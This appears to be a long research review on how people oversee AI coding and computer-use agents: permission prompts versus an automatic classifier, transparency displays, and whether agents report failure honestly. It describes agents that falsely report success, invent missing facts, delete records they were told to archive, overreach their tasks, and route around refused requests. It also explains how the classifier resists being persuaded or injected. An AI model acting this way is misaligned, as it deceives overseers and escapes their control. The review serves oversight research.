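To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They blocked the command 143 times (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

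Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so having people click through every prompt as a second line of defense would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

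Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like fatigue and fits the older research on complacency, although people who click quickly also see more prompts and may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Regular breaks would therefore leave most of the gap in place.

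The gap is too large to dismiss, but it may overstate how badly operators do in ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that threatens their own database. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier does less well on subtler ones. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

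Anthropic also sells the product, and it promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. In a blog post with the same title as the company's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve everything doesn't work. But Willison points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and wants more independent confirmation.

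Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and someone working on a live system may keep manual approval on because the work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

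A test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files provides even less evidence about the classifier. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded even with permission checks turned off.

### Noticing and deciding

People did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. The figure was 53.9 percent in another group, where a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest to the person.

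The model caught all seven overreach actions and referred them to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler might want a lounge pass. The participants also blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps because they saw only 18 of Yan's prompts, each describing an action in everyday words.

Claude Code's auto mode usually leaves the user out of the decision as well. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Control returns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked even if the user asks for them. To carry them out, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

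False alarms do much less harm when no operator has to review them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones. A slower check of the flagged actions cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent. The two stages together missed 17 percent of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

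Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, this classifier would correctly block about 8 and wrongly block about 40, so only about one block in six would be justified. Operators would soon learn to ignore such an alarm. An agent keeps responding to every block, and after a wrong one it usually needs only one more attempt.

### What the classifier can judge

The classifier reads the operator's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands because they might contain malicious text. The classifier's instructions are to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion.

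In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

The classifier can judge intent to some extent. It would have a fair chance of stopping the archive agent's first script, because the operator asked for archiving but the script deletes 13,000 records. It would probably allow the later run that copied the records to "archive_test". Copying is harmless, the operator had approved the deletion that followed, and nothing in the messages or commands shows that the company wipes the practice archive every Sunday.

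Developers mostly step in over problems of this second sort. When Wu and colleagues asked what made them intervene, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or had changed more than they asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught an error. But the difference suggests that people who click through commands will still push back on questions they have an opinion about.

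### Whether design causes the inattention

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people oversee agents badly, but blame how companies build and deploy agents. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions that arrive faster than they can assess them. Over time, users also lose the skill and awareness that good approvals require, as Bainbridge's process operators did.

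Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as evidence of good work when it trains its agents, a tired operator's approval counts as much as a careful operator's. Training could then favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make operators' later approvals even less careful.

They want developers to add friction at important moments, for instance by having operators record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Operators would review finished units of work instead of individual commands, and software would check whatever needs no judgment. Employers would rotate people between tasks, schedule breaks, have them practice without AI, and drop targets that penalize careful review. Employers could also plant known errors to test whether operators are still paying attention, as Anthropic did with its testers.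 Meeting a planted error every week also gives operators a better reason to keep looking.

So Mitchell and colleagues don't object to automatic checks in themselves. They disagree with those who expect better tools to solve the problem, arguing that tools are necessary but not sufficient because no interface can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this disagreement, because it compared the classifier only with people using ordinary prompts, not better ones.

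Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested better approval prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, some steps later, asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the last prompt looks fine. Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks where each file's contents came from. Its prompt shows the combined effect of the agent's steps next to the user's original instruction.

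Eighty people each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
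| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the improvement from top to bottom is large. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' view that design causes much of the inattention. However, the best prompt took people twice as long as the ordinary one, and they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Nobody could answer hundreds of such prompts a day, so they are practical only if software handles the routine actions.

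There is less evidence that oversight wears people down over months. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is more relevant because it covers 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people who reviewed it repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which makes it less likely that the agents had simply improved. If this is habituation, having operators review finished work instead of single commands won't by itself keep them alert.

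### A right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the run counted as a success until the researchers checked the agent's method.

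The agent's method was wrong by the standards of the field. Recognizing this required someone who knew those standards and could see what the agent had done. A classifier for dangerous commands would have missed the error, and so would an automatic check of the final numbers.

Passi and Singh argue that an operator needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, control its behavior, and be able to step in on time. They say companies mostly provide the last of these, through pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the knowledge and visibility an operator needs to judge when to step in.

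Complete records don't provide that visibility. Passi and Singh, who want transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", cite an example in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents and produced a message log of 7,230 words. The lead researcher in the laboratory gave the example of a plot of a walking fly's two front legs. The left and right legs alternate, so the lines should rise and fall in opposition. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis is wrong, and a biologist can see that in seconds.

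The plot will still look right if every label is shifted by one video frame. An agent can cause this shift when it passes data between Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1.

Passi and Singh also object to making the user the safety mechanism. Builders decide what operators can see, and employers decide whether operators have the time, training and authority to halt a run. An operator with none of these is there mainly to take the blame. This objection is consistent with Anthropic's finding that a person clicking "approve" is a poor safeguard, but Passi and Singh want organizations to support oversight properly, and a better classifier would not provide that support.

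### What is left for the operator

Even when software screens individual commands, the operator still has to judge whether the agent has understood the task and is doing it acceptably. They need a plan preview that shows how the agent interprets the task, so they can tell whether it has understood. To judge how the agent is doing the task, they also need a few checks that someone who knows the work has chosen in advance, such as the leg plot or the two record counts in the archive example.

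Operators also have to settle questions of consent, where the classifier is weakest. Only the user knows whether "clean up the PR" was meant to include rewriting the project's history. Prompts about consent should be rare, and they should state the consequence plainly and whether it is reversible. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro built a similar tool. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that it approved routine actions automatically about 90 percent of the time and sent anything sensitive to a person.

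Writing rules in advance is difficult. A third group in Yan's experiment could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action.

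An operator who takes over after repeated blocks is much like Bainbridge's operator summoned by an alarm. They need to know what the agent was trying to do, why the classifier stopped it, and what the agent has already changed. Blocks that never reach the operator matter too, because the agent continues another way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and kept working. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A user could then say "don't try anything that needs my password" instead of just "don't read my password file".

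Even a skimmed prompt showed the operator roughly what the agent was doing, so removing the prompts also removes that information. Another developer in the same study said that after bypassing permissions they were no longer sure what the agent was doing. More than half of the practitioners in the survey wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions. In auto mode, a short list of what the classifier blocked and what the agent did instead would restore some of the lost information, and an operator could read it in less time than the prompts used to take.

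## Does seeing more help people catch failures?

Operators still have to judge whether an agent has understood its task, largely from the displays, plans and reasons it shows them. Norman and the designers of the three-level transparency model expected that showing operators more would help them step in at the right moments. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since about 2014, and reviews of those experiments differ on how well it works.

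### Three reviews, different verdicts

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reach a cautiously favorable conclusion about transparency. From 1,714 search results, they kept 17 experiments, about half of them military, that compared less and more transparent automation in safety-critical work. The benefit depended on what participants had to do.

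| Participants' job | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the automation's proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three experiments and no change in a fourth; no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the automation and take over when needed | 5 | Mostly better awareness and performance, with some exceptions |
| Only monitor it | 6 | Unclear, because only one experiment measured performance, and it found no effect |

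*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) covered 81 studies and pooled some of their results statistically. Later experimenters cite both reviews for the conclusion that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

Rajabiyazdi (2023) was more skeptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, a doctoral project at the University of Toronto. The project found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. One analysis pooled ten that tested the effect of adding a single type of information, such as the automation's status, and Rajabiyazdi could not conclude from them that transparency improves task performance on average.

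This is a weaker claim than "transparency doesn't work", for statistical reasons. A meta-analysis turns each experiment's result into an effect size, the difference between the two conditions divided by the usual spread between people. It then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes the true effect varies from one experiment to the next.

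Suppose ten equally precise experiments find an average effect of 0.3, a small to moderate benefit. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each result has a sampling variance of 0.1, the standard error of the average is √((0.5² + 0.1) ÷ 10), or about 0.19. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −0.07 to 0.67, so the average benefit could be substantial or zero.

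A designer building a new display needs a different range, the prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in the next system is likely to fall. It allows for the differences between experiments, so in this example it runs from about −0.9 to 1.5, which means the new display might help a great deal or do real harm. TorCHI, a Toronto group that hosted a talk on this research, summarized the actual findings similarly, saying that different versions of the transparency principle had led to contradictory results even in similar contexts.

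Some of the disagreement comes from how the reviewers combined the experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded only whether each result went up, went down or stayed the same, because many of the experiments reported too few statistics to average. With this method, an experiment with 10 participants can count as much as one with 176, although the reviewers advise caution about the small ones. Averaging avoids this problem but can hide opposite effects. The ten experiments Rajabiyazdi averaged each added one type of information, but not always the same type. If reasons help operators and battery readings distract them, the average could be near zero and describe neither effect.

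Publication bias could affect all three reviews. Journals tend to print positive results, so adding any unpublished experiments would probably make transparency look worse. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias when presenting the results.

Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine learning system's help. The students saw a graph of the measurements that had influenced the system most, the rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that seeing these explanations improved the students' decisions.

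### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Whether transparency appears to help can also depend on how situation awareness is measured. In one drone experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved situation awareness on one standard measure but not on another. The second measure asks people to rate their own awareness, so it may reflect their confidence more than their knowledge.

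A single accuracy score can hide how people respond when the machine is wrong, which is what matters for catching failures. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. In half of the missions, the display also showed how the program made its calculations and how conditions such as rain would affect each vehicle. With this display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

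The same paper describes two earlier experiments with this task in which the gains came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Participants also became more inclined to agree with the program in general. In another experiment, people given more information rejected less of the wrong advice.

People can score better overall without catching more failures. Suppose, in a hypothetical experiment, that people with a plain display accept 80 percent of right advice and reject 60 percent of wrong advice. With a fuller display, they accept 90 percent of right advice and still reject 60 percent of wrong advice. If the program is right three times in four, their overall accuracy rises from 75 to 82.5 percent, and their sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.1 to 1.5. An experimenter would correctly report that transparency improved both measures, even though people caught no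 more failures than before.

Transparency can also lead people to check less. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that more transparency didn't make decisions more accurate but did reduce how often people verified the automation. Checking less is a benefit if the display already shows people what they need to know, but dangerous if it only looks thorough.

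Transparency also doesn't make up for a lack of time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge each piece of advice. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants got a message to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust in the automation was inappropriate. The message did not improve their accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

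### When the automation runs the whole plant

Experiments with professionals include some of the best evidence that transparency helps, and also the clearest case of it failing. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ship navigators interpreted the output of a system that avoids collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations. The display varied in how much it showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

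More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic normally made the system's reasoning harder to understand, but greater transparency canceled this effect. However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. Showing reasons can therefore make an operator's understanding more accurate while leaving less time to intervene. The experiment tested how well navigators understood the system, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would catch a bad maneuver.

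The results that bear most directly on AI agents come from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The first two concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems. The crews' displays showed what this automation was doing beside the components, and in the second experiment the crews also heard spoken messages about it.

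According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with more transparent displays responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages identified which piece of equipment had failed and also explained why.

In the third experiment, the automation followed procedures to run the plant by itself, including a cold start-up, and the crew stepped in when necessary. Some crews worked only from the plant's own readings. Others had extra displays that showed which part of the procedure the automation was carrying out, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts. An AI agent's activity log offers similar information. The extra displays did not improve situation awareness, workload or task success, and crews that had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less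 of the plant's information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. An operator reading the archive agent's log is likewise not looking at the archive. However, the automation and the displays both changed between the second and third experiments, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that what works for components will also work for agents.

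More information can also make people more complacent. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments for the US Army in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from a software agent that suggested route changes. In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept its bad suggestions, but further information that was open to interpretation made them more complacent, and their performance fell. In the second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference.

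This may be because reasons help most when people have no other way to check a suggestion. Once participants could compare the two routes themselves, they needed the agent's reasons less. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) found a similar pattern across five studies, including this one. Seeing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best results.

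### AI agents whose steps look reasonable

Much of this older research used automation that chose between a few options or followed a fixed procedure. An AI agent can take dozens of steps toward a loosely worded goal, and its operator often returns only when it has finished. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how people check such an agent's work. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files while the user sees its plan, screenshots and a written record of its actions.

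In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave the agent several tasks to run at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, which seemed to defeat the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

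The second study tested three ways to summarize a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that a family didn't want guest passes. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants noticed 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked summary and 65 percent with the specification. This ranking is tentative because the study tested each format on different tasks, with only two wrong answers per format. The specification took the longest to review.

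People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent looked up prices but not that it made one of them up. Most of the steps in a failed run may be sensible, so an operator who reviews the overall approach will find little to object to.

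For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with it and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
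| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The whole difference in accuracy comes from two right answers that participants no longer rejected. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before, somewhat faster, and were more confident when they missed one. The sample is small, so the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just statistically significant.

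Check marks may explain some of that confidence. The interface put a green check mark beside each requirement that was met according to the agent's own record, even if the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed it this way deliberately, and the design is probably realistic, since software that writes such a summary would often have little else to go on. Whatever led the archive agent to delete the records could also lead it to put a check mark beside "records archived".

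The study may understate how much a better display would help in everyday use. Participants could browse the web, and many did the task themselves, which would tend to narrow the differences between displays. Several said they wouldn't do that in ordinary work. Practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew, so an interface that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could lead them to watch later runs less closely.

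### Preventing errors and noticing them

Giving operators information before the agent acts may do more good than helping them follow it afterward. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements that differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. The agent took fewer problematic actions when supervision centered on a plan. But people with a plan were not correspondingly better at correcting such an action once it was visible.

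A team that counts only the errors left at the end can't tell whether operators are catching a larger share of errors or the agent is making fewer. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors in 100 runs, and its operators catch and correct 10 of them. After the team introduces plan reviews, the agent makes 20 errors and the operators correct 5. Uncorrected errors have fallen from 30 to 15, but operators still catch only a quarter of all errors. The team shouldn't expect them to be any more likely than before to notice if the agent departs from an approved plan.

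Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean setting an agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts. They distinguish it from monitoring a run and auditing it later, and consider all three necessary. The results from live websites support this distinction. Interviews in the live-website study suggest that people stepped in when they could tell that a particular moment called for their judgment, and that giving them more controls was not enough.

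Operators who check an agent's work may still not know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

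Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28 percent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second. They didn't fix it in the other 43 tasks, but rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those (79 percent). When the check failed, however, they readily identified faulty code.

The researchers then traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

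| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which makes 28 in all.)

In one task, the agent had to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily expose the error, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should return to zero.

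People mostly went wrong before they had any evidence to interpret. They were willing to check, but many only reran an example or asked the agent to look over its own code. A fuller record of the agent's steps probably wouldn't have helped them, because if the agent overlooked refunds, for example, the record wouldn't include a test of them. In five tasks, people produced evidence that revealed the problem but misread it. A clearer display might prevent that kind of failure.

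More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect.

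### How long a scare lasts

A visible failure might make people more careful afterward. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 percent) when the defective task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when a task with correct code came in between. A single good result may have restored their trust, much as steady reliability had done in the engine gauge experiment.

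The 9 percent figure comes from only six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Some defects were also much harder than others, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent, although the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Over the whole experiment, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before the visible failure (39 percent) or after it (40 percent). So the short-lived effect is plausible but far from established. If it is real, an employer who plants an error once a week to keep operators alert may get only a few minutes of extra care.

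The improvement in the second round is more encouraging. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, participants checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the actual requirements, and they were better at recognizing what the results meant. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

The feedback may have taught people how to check, or only warned them that the tasks contained hidden errors. Their confidence on the tasks with silent defects barely changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Operators in ordinary work seldom get such prompt and reliable feedback on what they missed. A third of the tasks in the experiment had a silent defect, a far higher rate than most people would accept from an agent they use every day. For both reasons, people may well catch fewer silent defects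 at work than in the experiment.

### Which information helps with which failures

Taken together, these experiments suggest that the kind of information matters more than the amount.

| What is going wrong | Information that helps | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A single component has failed or is acting unexpectedly | Its state and the cause, shown next to the component | Good: two simulator experiments with licensed crews |
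| The agent recommends the wrong option | The factors behind the choice, if the operator can check them | Mixed: people often accept more good advice without rejecting more bad advice |
| The agent has misunderstood the goal | A plan to review before it acts | Moderate: one study of 48 people, who prevented more errors but were not correspondingly better at correcting them |
| One detail is wrong in a sensible-looking process | The requirements and the agent's assumptions, with evidence for each | Weak: promising in one small study, no gain in another |
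| Finished work contains a silent defect | The result of a test aimed at the requirement it breaks | Indirect: people recognized the defect in 30 of the 35 tasks in which they produced such evidence |
| An automatic check has failed | The failed check and an explanation | Good for short programming tasks |

The useful items in the table mostly concern the task or its results. Approval prompts that stated the combined effect of an agent's actions also succeeded, which fits this pattern. The table omits a full record of the agent's actions because that has the least support. Such a record didn't help in the third nuclear experiment, and people who read one with Magentic-UI missed nearly half of the wrong answers. For the archive job, the evidence favors a preview that includes the word "delete" and the two record counts, shown where the operator is already looking. It gives little support to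 a longer log.

This reading is weakened because nobody has compared all these kinds of information on the same failures, and the experiments differ in their tasks, participants and base rates. People who favor fuller transparency could reasonably reply that the disappointing displays were badly designed. In the third nuclear experiment, for instance, designers could have put the automation's activities on the plant displays instead of separate ones.

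A decisive experiment would hold the failures constant and change only what operators see. It could randomly assign people to one of four displays:

- the agent's final report;
- the report and a log of its steps;
- the report, the log, and the agent's reasons and assumptions;
- the report and a few results measured independently of the agent, next to the operator's requirements.

If more information alone helps, people should catch more failures with each addition to the first display. If they mainly need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, most of the improvement should come from the independent results rather than the log or the reasons. Comparing the same log on a separate screen and beside the work would show whether placement explains the nuclear result.

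Each person would supervise about 20 runs while doing other work, and only one of those runs would fail. The experimenters would count the failures people caught separately from the good runs they stopped, because a combined accuracy score could improve even if people caught no more failures. The failures should include misread goals, invented details and silent defects, because a display that helps people notice one kind may not help them notice another.

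The experiment would also have to be much larger than the recent studies. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the share of failures caught from 50 to 65 percent, it would need about 170 failures per display. If each person saw one failure, testing four displays would require about 680 people, and measuring the effect on each kind of failure separately would require several times as many. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 wrong answers per display, so it could reliably detect only an increase from 50 to about 85 percent. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used 1,053 people, so a large AI company could run an experiment with four displays.

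## Do agents know when they are failing, and do they say so?

Operators learn most of what they know about a run from the agent's plan, messages and final report. These can warn of trouble only if the agent has some sign of the trouble and passes it on. Suppose the archive agent has deleted all 13,000 records and reports that it archived them. It could have come to write that in three ways.

An agent that deletes records it was told to archive, then reports success, may have had no sign of the error, because every command ran and nothing contradicted its reading of "archive" as "delete". It may have noticed that the archive was empty but decided that the count was slow to update. Or it may have recognized that the records were gone and reported success anyway. The operator reads the same report in all three cases, but different signals would expose the failure in each.

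| What happened | Signals that could work | Signals that probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of the error | A plan preview; a check against something the agent didn't produce | Stated doubt; the agent's own tests |
| Evidence explained away | A list of the warnings and odd results the agent dismissed; a second model that reads the record | Stated doubt, if the agent has talked itself out of it |
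| Error recognized, success reported | A comparison of the report with the record; an instruction to disclose problems | The final report by itself |

### What a report of success is worth

In the desktop tasks used to test CURA, agents claimed success at the end of nine in ten failed runs. Research on long programming jobs gives a fuller picture because it compares what agents report after failing with what they report after succeeding. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine leading models 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. Each request allowed two to four hours of work and built on the code the agent had already written. Hidden tests graded the work on each request, and the agents failed 65 percent of the requests.

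Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 2,157 final reports without knowing which model had written them or whether the step had passed. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. In another 26 percent, it mentioned a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway. The agent gave no final report in 19 percent of failed steps and blamed the time limit in 3 percent.

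Agents also reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 73 percent of the steps they passed, so a clean report of this kind is weak evidence that the step succeeded. Steps with a clean report had a 57 percent chance of having failed, compared with 65 percent for all steps. The same figures imply a chance of about 77 percent for steps that ended any other way. An operator who treated every ending except a clean report as an alarm would catch 48 percent of failures and wrongly flag 27 percent of good steps, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6.

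Because the grading was strict, some of these reports may have been more reasonable than they appear from the figures. In 88 percent of failures on the steps that asked for faster code, the code produced correct output but wasn't faster than a reference solution. An agent could accurately call such work finished.

Agents that named a problem and stopped had a median of 66 minutes left, so an operator who read the report could have told them to carry on, though the experiment doesn't show whether they would have succeeded. Zeng and colleagues also found that when the same model passed a step in one attempt and failed it in another, the two sessions lasted about equally long. This is a problem for monitors like CURA, which rely heavily on failing agents working longer.

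### When the agent has no sign of the error

Agents in the experiment typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. But an agent that misreads a specification can write tests that contain the same mistake, so its incorrect code passes them. Public tests can also miss mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of floats (boxes that text flows around) wrong. Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden tests.

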